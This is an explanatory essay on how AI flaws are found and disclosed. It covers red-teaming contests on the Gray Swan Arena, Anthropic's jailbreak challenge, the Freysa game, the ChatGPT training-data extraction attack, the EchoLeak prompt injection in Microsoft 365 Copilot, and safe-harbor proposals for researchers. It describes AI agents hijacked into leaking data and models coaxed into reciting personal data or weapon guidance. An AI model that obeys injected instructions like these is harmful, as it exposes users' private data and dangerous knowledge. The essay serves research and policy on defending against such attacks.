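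Critics also worry that the public can't tell whether a company is fixing serious problems or merely buying silence. The Effective Altruism Forum post asks companies to publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, leaving out details that would help an attacker. OpenAI could do something similar for the biology prize by publishing how many people took part, how many succeeded and how long it took to block each jailbreak. The figures from Anthropic's challenge show that this is possible without revealing the jailbreaks. Such figures would embarrass a company whose safeguards often failed, but that isn't a good reason to hide them.

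The case for keeping ordinary software flaws secret for a long time is weakening. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish high-severity and critical flaws that it finds in other people's software after 30 days instead of 90, and other flaws after 45, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic reasons that when one model finds a flaw, someone using another model is increasingly likely to find it too.

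If someone else has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw each month, the chance over three months is about 14 percent. At 30 percent a month, it is about 66 percent. By then the software's users may be the only people who don't know about the danger. A shorter deadline pushes the maker to release a fix sooner, but it gives small open-source projects less time. Anthropic therefore plans to include a suggested patch where it can and to agree with maintainers on how quickly it sends large batches of reports.

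The argument applies less well to a universal jailbreak for biology. Others may rediscover it too, but users can't protect themselves by installing an update, and publishing the text would mostly help people who want the forbidden answers. Even for software, Anthropic will negotiate a longer timetable when a flaw is unusually hard to fix. OpenAI can reasonably keep the jailbreak's wording secret for as long as it works, but the public should be able to learn that it exists.

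## The Gray Swan Arena and other prize contests

In a prize contest, unlike a bug bounty, the organizers pick the targets, set a closing date and pay whoever does best. This can bring hundreds of people to the same systems within a few weeks. The best-known contests run on the Arena, a website owned by Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh that tests AI developers' models before release.

Contests suit hobbyists, who already jailbreak for fun. On their own, they attack whichever model seems amusing, but in a contest everyone chooses from the same tasks. The organiser also records failed attacks, which avoids the selection effect that made the Chevrolet chatbot look weak. Contestants get a ranking and perhaps some money. They also have permission, so *q* is close to zero for anyone who follows the rules.

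The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse one of the Arena's contests. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that real attackers keep adapting their methods to each target. This is another reason to hold contests, since a fixed list of known attacks goes out of date, while people competing for a prize adapt much as real attackers would.

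### How the Arena works

Gray Swan held its first contest, the Jailbreaking Championship, in September 2024. The 631 participants made 100,000 attempts on 25 models for $40,000 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2024). In October the company launched the Arena as a permanent site for such contests. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), chief executive Matt Fredrikson recalled that contestants in the first contest often jailbroke open-source Chinese models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, he said, but clever contestants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

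Contestants now mostly attack agents, and they do it in a sandbox, a sealed-off imitation of the place where an agent would work. If the agent manages an inbox, for example, the emails are fake, so making the agent forward a private message harms nobody. Gray Swan and outside testers check whether an agent could escape the sandbox, and the company monitors agents during contests. A person must direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent.

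Models on the public Arena keep their safeguards. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI developers, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and admits only vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. The restriction makes sense because a sandbox can't stop a model without safeguards from telling a contestant something dangerous, but it also means the public learns least about the riskiest tests.

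### The 2025 agent contest

From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the Arena held a contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their operators' rules. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the main sponsor, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed. Andy Zou and colleagues, some of whom work for Gray Swan, describe the contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

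The organisers wrote 44 scenarios and released them in four waves. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, and the contestant tried to see someone else's. Others involved forbidden purchases, banned content or goals that conflicted with the agent's instructions. The organisers hid the models' names so contestants couldn't single out a company they disliked. Software judged each claimed success, and the UK institute's staff ruled on appeals.

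*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest that covered only indirect prompt injection. An attack normally had to leave no trace in the agent's final reply to the user.

| | 2025 agent contest | Follow-up contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
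| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Successes per attempt, all models | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Most and least resistant model | 1.5% and 6.5% | 0.5% and 8.5% |

In both contests, more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was much less common. A developer can therefore learn something from a rival's failures. Customers learn less, because seven of the 22 models in the 2025 contest remained anonymous at their developers' request.

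The scoring discouraged people from repeating one trick. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* explains that a contestant scored only once for each scenario on each model. The top 100 people shared $45,000, and another $45,000 was divided among individual successes, so each was worth less as the number of successes grew. The first people to beat a target also earned bonuses. The five leaders all finished with 924 successes, which suggests that they ran out of targets, and speed decided their order.

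Gray Swan (2025) reports that 161 people won money, with the top ten taking about $53,700, or 31 percent of the total. Entrants averaged $86 each for about 900 attempts. If an attempt took one minute, that would be 15 hours' work at less than $6 an hour, so most contestants must have had another reason to enter. One was the chance of a job. The top ten won fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute, and by June 2025 the company had hired more than ten Arena participants as contractors (Gray Swan, 2025).

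Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, began jailbreaking models because he found it funny to watch them fail. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that he entered more than 1,000 Arena challenges in almost a year and earned $10,000, less than $10 per challenge. He also came to think the work mattered, because people try to use powerful models to cause harm.

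The prizes cost the sponsors about $2.77 per successful attack, while OpenAI's security bounty paid an average award of $590.95. But many of the 62,000 successful attacks were variations on the same few ideas, and the developers still had to work out how to defend against them.

### Why the success rate isn't a user's risk

The summary of Zou's talk on the Arena, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives a rate of one violation every 25 chats, though the final figures work out at about one in 29. Every chat in the contest was an attempted attack, so the rate doesn't show how often an agent will go wrong in ordinary use, such as booking travel, where hardly any chats are attacks.

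The rate also depends on what the researchers count. When Zou and colleagues divide successes by sessions instead of attempts, the rate for the same contest is 12.7 percent. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 percent. The scoring also lowers the rate per attempt, because someone who beats a target has no reason to attack it again, while someone who fails may try a hundred more times. The total therefore contains many more failures than it would if people kept repeating their best attack.

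The paper's most dramatic figure, a 100 percent success rate, means that contestants made every model fail at least once in every scenario. One version of Claude faced about 110,000 chats, or 2,500 per scenario. If each had only a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a given scenario would be

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92 percent

That matters against a persistent attacker but says little about how often an agent fails in ordinary use.

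For an ordinary user, the expected number of hijackings in a month is

*n* × *a* × *s*

where *n* is the number of pages, emails and other items the agent reads, *a* is the share that contain an attack aimed at such agents, and *s* is the chance that the attack works. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 items a month, one in 100,000 contains an attack, and *s* is 3.4 percent. The user can expect 0.00034 hijackings a month, or one every 240 years or so. If ten million people used the agent, though, there would be about 3,400 hijackings a month. A contest provides evidence about *s* but none about *a*.

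Even as an estimate of *s*, the contest rate can be too high or too low. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker usually has to guess. But a real attacker can also practise in private and plant only the attack that worked best, whereas the contest rate includes everybody's failures. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the success rate ranged from 2.5 percent on the most resistant model to 53 percent on the least resistant. An average over all attempts is therefore not an upper limit on what a skilled attacker could do with the same information.

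The rates are more useful for comparing models within one contest. In the follow-up, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, so the number of attackers probably doesn't explain the big differences between models. Skill was less evenly spread. The researchers found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios and models with only small changes, and four people had written all the attacks in four of those families. Without those four people, the contest might have missed some of its most important findings.

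### The relaunch and the shrinking pool of testers

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on October 20, 2026, with its largest contest so far. The contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, offered $300,000 in prizes sponsored by the AI developers Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios were scheduled to appear each week until November 2.

Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed no results as of December 1, but it didn't mention the relaunch either, so this is only weak evidence that none had been published. In 2025 the company published its first figures about a month after the contest closed, and the paper came out in July.

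Fredrikson told Kahn that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who happened to be good at tricking models. At that time, contestants mainly had to persuade a chatbot to say something. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the contestant has to set up a test environment and place text where the agent will read it. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do this.

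He puts the Arena's community at about 15,000, based on participation in its Discord channel, and says it would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people interested. Joining a chat group is much easier than attacking an agent, so this number could hold steady while the number of capable testers fell. The drop from almost 2,000 contestants to 464 seems to support him, but the second contest was shorter and had less than a quarter of the prize money. In a December press release, Gray Swan (2026) claimed more than 23,000 red-teamers but didn't say how it had counted them.

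Fredrikson sells this service, so he benefits if AI companies believe that good testers are rare and that Gray Swan has them. Gray Swan also uses contestants' attacks to train two products, one that attacks AI systems automatically and one that blocks attacks. Investors valued the company at $200 million, according to Forbes. Its other founder, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation while Gray Swan tests OpenAI's models. Still, the claim that the pool of good testers is shrinking is somewhat more credible because it is an awkward admission for a company that advertises thousands of testers.

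The new Arena has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and its best performers can get invitations to paid testing work. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. Software may also do some of this testing, since OpenAI's automated attacker did far better than human contestants on a copy of the follow-up contest (Help Net Security, *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test*, 2026).

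### Three contests that rewarded different things

In August 2023, visitors to the hacker convention DEF CON could attack models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 participants. Contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, and the winners received a graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Contestants earned points for problems that OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) groups under misinformation, privacy and harm to society.

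Anyone who tried all 21 tasks had less than two and a half minutes for each, so participants could find many kinds of easy flaws but were unlikely to find attacks that take a weekend to develop. That was reasonable in 2023, when easy flaws were plentiful, and CyberScoop reported that the event exposed wide gaps in the models' safety systems.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by its new classifiers. The contest had eight levels, each with a forbidden question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported that the system withstood attacks for five days before four participants passed all eight levels. Only one of them found what the company considered a true universal jailbreak.

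In an earlier private round, Anthropic had offered a reward only for a universal jailbreak, and nobody won. Willison was disappointed by that goal because a jailbreak that works on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The public challenge partly addressed his objection, since its levels showed how far people got. It also showed that a person could defeat all eight levels within a week, which Anthropic's automated test had not shown. In that test, 4.4 percent of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks succeeded against the classifiers.

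Freysa, launched in November 2024, was a game in which an AI agent controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had one rule, never to give it away. Players paid for each message they sent, and anyone who persuaded the agent to break the rule won the pot. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), one of 195 players succeeded on the 482nd attempt.

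The fee began at $10 and rose by 0.78 percent with every message, and 70 percent of each fee went into a pot that started at $3,000, as SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa* explains. The price of message number *k* was therefore

$10 × 1.0078*ᵏ*⁻¹

By message 482, the fee was about $420. Paying that much to try for $47,000 makes sense only if the chance of winning is above 0.9 percent. The first message cost $10 and the prize was $3,000, so a 0.33 percent chance was enough. The formula implies that players paid about $53,000 in total and that the pot reached about $40,000. The reported prize was somewhat higher, perhaps because the cryptocurrency rose in value during the game.

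| Contest | What earned the reward | People | Average attempts or messages per person | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | Many different flaws in 50 minutes | 2,244 | 74 | A graphics card |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Passing eight hard levels | 339 | About 885 | $55,000 shared by four teams |
| Freysa, 2024 | Being first to break one rule | 195 | 2.5 | About $47,000 |

The number of attempts per person depended heavily on what an attempt cost. Anthropic's contestants tried hundreds of times because attempts were free. Freysa's players paid for each message, so they had reason to think carefully before sending one and little reason to explore. Freysa also stopped at the first success, which is exciting for players but reveals only one weakness to a developer. Free attempts and several prizes are much better for finding flaws to fix.

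Later games copied Freysa's format. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs one, says 14,959 people sent its agent 64,526 messages and five won, a success rate of 0.008 percent per message. The Arena's rate was more than 400 times higher. The two rates can't show which system was safer. Stormrae's agent may have been better protected, but its players averaged about four messages each, and many may never have attacked a model before.

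### Do contests keep people out of trouble?

Some people hope that contests will divert probers from targets where they could do harm. Microsoft gave a related reason for its contest on prompt injection in email. In *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025), it said it wanted to teach people about the problem and give them a "safe yet realistic environment" for trying such attacks.

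The Arena could plausibly draw hobbyists away from deployed systems, such as a car dealer's chatbot, by offering them a puzzle and recognition from other enthusiasts. But most hobbyists weren't doing much damage to begin with. Those who want a wide audience may still prefer the car dealer's chatbot, since few people outside the field follow an Arena leaderboard.

Contests have much less to offer people with other motives. A customer who wants £8,000 of goods for £1,600 has no use for a ranking. A seller of stolen access can earn money every month, while the average contestant in 2025 got $86. A spy wants a particular organisation's secrets, which no contest can legally offer. The people who cause the most harm are therefore probably the hardest to divert to contests.

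Contests could also create probers. Suppose 1 percent of 2,000 contestants would otherwise have harmed somebody, and the contest diverts half of them. That prevents ten people from causing harm. If the contest also teaches 500 beginners to attack agents, and 2 percent of them later misuse the skill, ten more people cause harm, which cancels the gain. Nobody knows the real percentages. Beginners who want to cause harm can already learn from published jailbreaks, though.

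The published accounts of these contests don't show whether the contests prevent harm, because they count only what people did during a contest, not what the same people did elsewhere or would have done without it. Bettridge's story is about a man who was already jailbreaking for fun and found a better place to do it, so it isn't evidence that the Arena prevented harm.

An organiser could test the claim by admitting half the applicants at random and asking the rest to wait for the next contest. With everyone's consent, AI companies could then compare how often people in each group broke the rules of ordinary products over the next few months. If the people admitted broke fewer rules, diversion would be the likely reason. The test would miss anyone who used a second account or never applied, which would probably include most criminals, but it could still show whether contests divert the hobbyists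 they attract.

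## The ChatGPT training-data leak and reporting without an invitation

Contestants on the Arena have permission to attack the models, but people who find a flaw in an ordinary product often do not. They must decide for themselves whom to tell and how long to wait before publishing. In 2023, researchers found that an outsider could make ChatGPT output parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They recorded the dates, so their disclosure can be followed from start to finish.

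### From discovery to publication

On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind was working on a different paper when he noticed ChatGPT responding strangely to one kind of prompt. His team didn't understand what he had found until July 31, when they compared the output with The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and found long passages that appeared in both. In their post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers say they sent OpenAI a draft paper on August 30, discussed the attack with the company and published on November 28.

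The team published exactly 90 days after reporting the flaw to OpenAI, a standard waiting period in computer security. The delay gives a company time to act before attackers learn about a flaw, and the fixed deadline discourages it from putting the work off. The team thought that sending a draft within a month of understanding the problem was quick, but a short warning on July 31 would have given OpenAI 30 more days.

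In early August several other people noticed the same odd behaviour, and at least one posted about it. Like Nasr's team at first, they didn't realise that the text came from training data. But anyone who made the right comparison could have worked it out, which was a good reason not to wait much longer than 90 days.

Seven of the paper's ten authors listed Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals, as an affiliation. That gave them an obvious interest in finding a flaw in ChatGPT, but they also sent drafts to the makers of the other models they studied, and anyone could check the recited passages against public text. The affiliation probably also helped them get OpenAI's attention, an advantage most people who find a flaw don't have.

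### How much ChatGPT revealed

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data. The longest was over 4,000 characters. The passages included poems, computer code, sexually explicit text and the personal details of dozens of people.

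ChatGPT might have invented some of this, so the researchers assembled nine terabytes of public web text and counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly. The test was strict, since they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens when they checked news articles written after the datasets. But it also missed many real matches. Of 494 sampled outputs, the researchers found 150 on the web through manual searches, but only 70 in their nine terabytes.

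They then searched 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays. About 16.9 percent, or some 2,500, contained details that actually appeared in the web text. This isn't a count of victims, because the same details could recur and the label also covered things like web addresses.

The researchers estimate that someone with more money could have extracted about a gigabyte of training data. This estimate is much less certain than the count of 10,000 passages, because it assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new text at a similar rate to GPT-Neo, an older open model.

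Every passage the team verified had already been on the public web, so the attack did not expose secrets that only OpenAI held. It could still have hurt someone who had since taken their phone number offline. The same weakness would be far more serious in a model trained on patients' records, and the researchers warn developers not to train models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards.

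When the team tried an older method on ChatGPT, only 0.02 percent of the tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from its training data, which made it look safer than other models. The new attack raised that rate about 150 times. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave like a helpful assistant, and this hid the memorised text without removing it. A hundred million people were using ChatGPT each week, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had noticed how much it could recite.

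### Why blocking the attack didn't fix the flaw

404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* called the attack notable because it worked on a deployed product whose model OpenAI keeps closed. 404 Media later reported that ChatGPT had begun flagging requests like the researchers' as violations of its terms of service and content policy.

The researchers had predicted that blocking their request would be easy. Their post distinguishes an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, from the vulnerability that makes the attack possible. Here the vulnerability was that ChatGPT had memorised training text and that a user could make it stop answering in its usual way. A completely different exploit might still extract the same text.

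The warning also meant that anyone who repeated the attack to check whether OpenAI had dealt with it would now be breaking the terms of service.

### EchoLeak and the ordinary kind of disclosure

Two years later, Microsoft handled a flaw in a way that looks much more like ordinary software security. The flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at the security firm Aim found that an outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could pass confidential information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

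Reddy and Gujral (2025) give the timeline in *EchoLeak*. Aim reported the flaw privately in January 2025, and Microsoft started fixing it in the spring and finished in May. On June 11, Aim published its research and the flaw appeared in a public catalogue as CVE-2025-32711. These catalogue numbers let customers, journalists and other researchers be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. The company had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak in a real attack.

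Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection stealing data from an AI product in use. This claim is doubtful because only Aim's researchers are known to have carried out the attack, and the blog Embrace The Red had reported similar flaws in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in 2023.

| | ChatGPT training data | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | August 30, 2023 | January 2025 |
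| Publication | November 28, 2023 | June 11, 2025 |
| Time between them | 90 days | More than four months |
| What the company did | Began flagging the request | Closed the route on its servers |
| What remained possible | Other ways to extract memorised text | Other prompt injections |

Like other prompt injections, EchoLeak had no complete fix, but Microsoft could change the ordinary software that carried the data out of the company. In the ChatGPT leak, the harm was in the answer itself, which contained the training data.

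### Three ways AI flaws differ

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw has a definite fix, because then everyone knows when it is safe to publish. A developer that has only blocked one exploit can't honestly say the danger is over. If researchers waited for a fix for memorisation, they might never publish, so a fixed deadline makes even more sense for AI than for ordinary software.

Many AI flaws affect several companies. As far as Nasr's team could tell, their attack worked only on one version of ChatGPT, but every model they tested had memorised some training text. Jailbreaks that work on one company's model often work on its rivals' models too. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to tell a dozen organisations about a flaw could take a day or more.

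Telling everyone makes it harder to keep the details private. If each of 12 recipients has a 2 percent chance of letting them slip, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22 percent

That risk is usually worth taking when the flaw is easy to rediscover, because a developer that hasn't heard about the flaw can't protect its users from it. The choice is harder for a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons, which is a good reason to send the jailbreak's full text only to developers whose models it affects.

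Finally, a flaw may be a matter of degree. About 3 percent of ChatGPT's output under the new attack was copied from its training data, 150 times the older method's 0.02 percent. If a patch had cut this to 0.3 percent, ChatGPT would have copied a tenth as much as before, but still 15 times as much as under the older method. The company might call the flaw fixed while the researchers disagreed, and no software test could settle the argument until they agreed on how much copying is acceptable.

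### What an uninvited researcher risks

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had uncovered flaws in their models. Companies could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, though they add that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

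Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. The artist Reid Southen found that its generator could produce images very close to copyrighted ones, and the company repeatedly suspended him without warning. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses, making it hard to open a new account. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed someone's rights and cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". As written, the warning applies to infringers rather than researchers, but researchers testing whether the generator copies images have to produce such copies themselves.

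Southen is one of the paper's authors, and much of its evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. The authors withhold the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved, and they acknowledge that their sample leaves out researchers who were too worried to start. So the paper shows that companies have suspended people doing such research, but not how often.

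Even a small risk of a ban can strongly deter a researcher, who may need the same account for other work. Suppose a researcher has a 2 percent chance of a ban that would set back $10,000 worth of work. The expected penalty, *qL* in the incentive test, is $200. A fraudster with a 50 percent chance of losing a $10 account has an expected penalty of $5. The ban deters the researcher 40 times as strongly, although the company would much rather deter the fraudster.

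Fear of a ban can also change what people study and whom they tell. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who studied milder attacks than the ones that worried them most, or shared their findings only with close contacts, neither of which helps a developer fix the worst flaws.

Researchers worry about lawsuits too. The Justice Department's policy covers only criminal charges, so a company can still bring a civil claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The company might well lose, but defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a researcher who wins. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in court that the newspaper's tests of its model amounted to hacking.

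### The copyright exemption that failed

Microsoft sued Storm-2139 partly under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital locks. The Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions every three years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). Security researchers already had one, and petitioners asked for another to cover research into whether AI systems are trustworthy, such as tests for bias.

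The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns on security law, supported the request. It said the lack of legal protection was probably discouraging research, citing the large number of people who had signed a letter of concern.

In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that one reason was insufficient evidence that Section 1201 significantly deterred this work. In Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office says her office examined each harm the petitioners alleged and concluded that an exemption would not fix it. She stresses that the office was not judging whether the research was a good idea.

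The signatures and the refusal are compatible, because a long list of names shows that people are worried but not which law worries them. If they mainly fear losing their accounts, a copyright exemption would help them little, since a company could still ban them under its own terms.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy called the decision a partial win because the Copyright Office had concluded, as Alger (2024) reports in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, that common techniques for testing AI don't violate Section 1201. If that is right, a researcher who only types prompts doesn't need an exemption. But a court could still decide that bypassing a content filter counts as breaking a digital lock, a question that Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139 raised two months after the decision. A written promise from the company would therefore still be useful.

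### Two safe harbors and a shared report

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which a company wouldn't sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this, which made their existing promises much less reassuring.

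A company can't promise immunity from criminal law. This matters most for image generators, because producing certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the tester's purpose. The paper asks governments to deal with those cases.

The second promise is a technical safe harbor, which protects a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to provide it. A university or nonprofit could vet researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company can trace back to that institution. The University of Michigan already did something similar for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Or a company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, ideally with an independent reviewer, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

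In 2025 a larger group, including some of the people who had found the ChatGPT leak, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. It makes three proposals, summarised in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025): researchers would describe flaws on a standard form, companies would offer legal and technical safe harbors, and a new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to every affected developer and track what each one did.

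Ordinary software has had a similar center, CERT/CC at the Software Engineering Institute, since 1988. It takes reports of flaws, contacts the affected companies and publishes advisories once they have fixes. A company can't keep a flaw secret by ignoring the person who found it, because CERT/CC knows about it too.

Zhu and colleagues built a working version of the form, called FLARE-AI, and released it in July 2026. People reporting a problem first answer a few questions to identify its type, then see only the questions that apply. They must fill in six fields and may fill in up to 30. The form directs anyone who has found child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities instead of accepting a copy, because possessing such material can be a crime.

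### Whether a safe harbor would shelter abusers

Companies have good reason to hesitate. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent types much the same words as someone who wants to make one, so their logs may look identical. The spies in Anthropic's GTG-1002 case pretended to be a security firm, and others would surely pretend to be academics if that kept their accounts open.

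An appeals process would also make mistakes. In an invented example, 1,000 banned users claim to be researchers, but only 100 are telling the truth. Reviewers believe 90 percent of the real researchers and 5 percent of the impostors. They restore accounts for 90 researchers and 45 impostors, so a third of the people they let back in are abusers.

Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbor should depend on what people did, not on who they say they are. Someone who broke the law, harmed other users or never reported the flaw would get no protection. Someone posing as a researcher could qualify only by promptly giving the company a useful report, which few criminals want to do. This is a convincing defence of the legal promise, because a court can examine the whole record afterwards.

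The argument is less convincing as a reason to keep accounts open. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon could get them through a jailbreak, report it the same day and keep what they had learned. For the most dangerous subjects, vetting people beforehand makes more sense. A company could also block the dangerous answers without closing the account, which would slow down an abuser but spare a researcher's other work.

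Vetting through universities would exclude many capable people. The best performer on the original Gray Swan Arena was a Melbourne lawyer, who might have struggled to find an academic sponsor. Companies might also prefer partners who rarely criticise them, as the authors acknowledge. It would be better to combine the two methods by requiring vetting for research on weapons and offering everybody else an appeal.

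### What companies had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI was the first developer to act, extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the limits were still unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* concluded that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

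HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a standard promise for AI research introduced in January 2026, is meant to address the dispute over who judges good faith. It refers companies and researchers who disagree to common best practices in security research. That is fairer than letting the company decide, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute, and researchers have fewer agreed practices for AI than for ordinary software.

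*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reviews what the main developers would accept in August 2026. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several of those developers. The table combines this review with the other proposals and announcements.

| Organisation | What it offered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A safe harbor for some model research and a bounty for biology jailbreaks | The bounty requires approval and a non-disclosure agreement |
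| Anthropic | An open channel for hacking jailbreaks and a closed bounty for those involving weapons | Other jailbreaks have no open channel |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Neither has a place to explain how a jailbreak works |
| Meta | A programme for conventional security flaws | It excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | An email address for problems with models | It doesn't guarantee a reply |
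| HackerOne | A standard safe harbor for AI research | It binds only the companies that adopt it |
| FLARE-AI | One report for all affected developers | Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports in July |

Anthropic's channel for hacking jailbreaks comes closest to ordinary coordinated disclosure. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can tell other affected developers and publish at a time agreed with Anthropic. Other coverage calls the programme a bounty, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it pays nothing. They attribute its openness to pressure from the US government, which reportedly cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its launch because of a hacking jailbreak. That is plausible, but it may also have been easier to start with hacking because researchers and companies in that field already had disclosure practices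 to copy.

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because fixing them takes long-term work, which is much the same reason OpenAI gave in 2023. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Even if Google is right, a slow fix is no reason to refuse a report. The company could acknowledge the report, say how serious it thinks the problem is and explain what it plans to do.

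Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies would rather not know about dangerous flaws, because a written report of one could later help someone who sues the company for negligence. They cite OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm as evidence that developers worry about this. That support shows OpenAI cared about liability, but not that any company ignored a report because of it, since reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is overworked.

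In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. If he had posted the jailbreak on X, the company would probably have noticed it much sooner, but people who wanted the instructions would probably have found it too.
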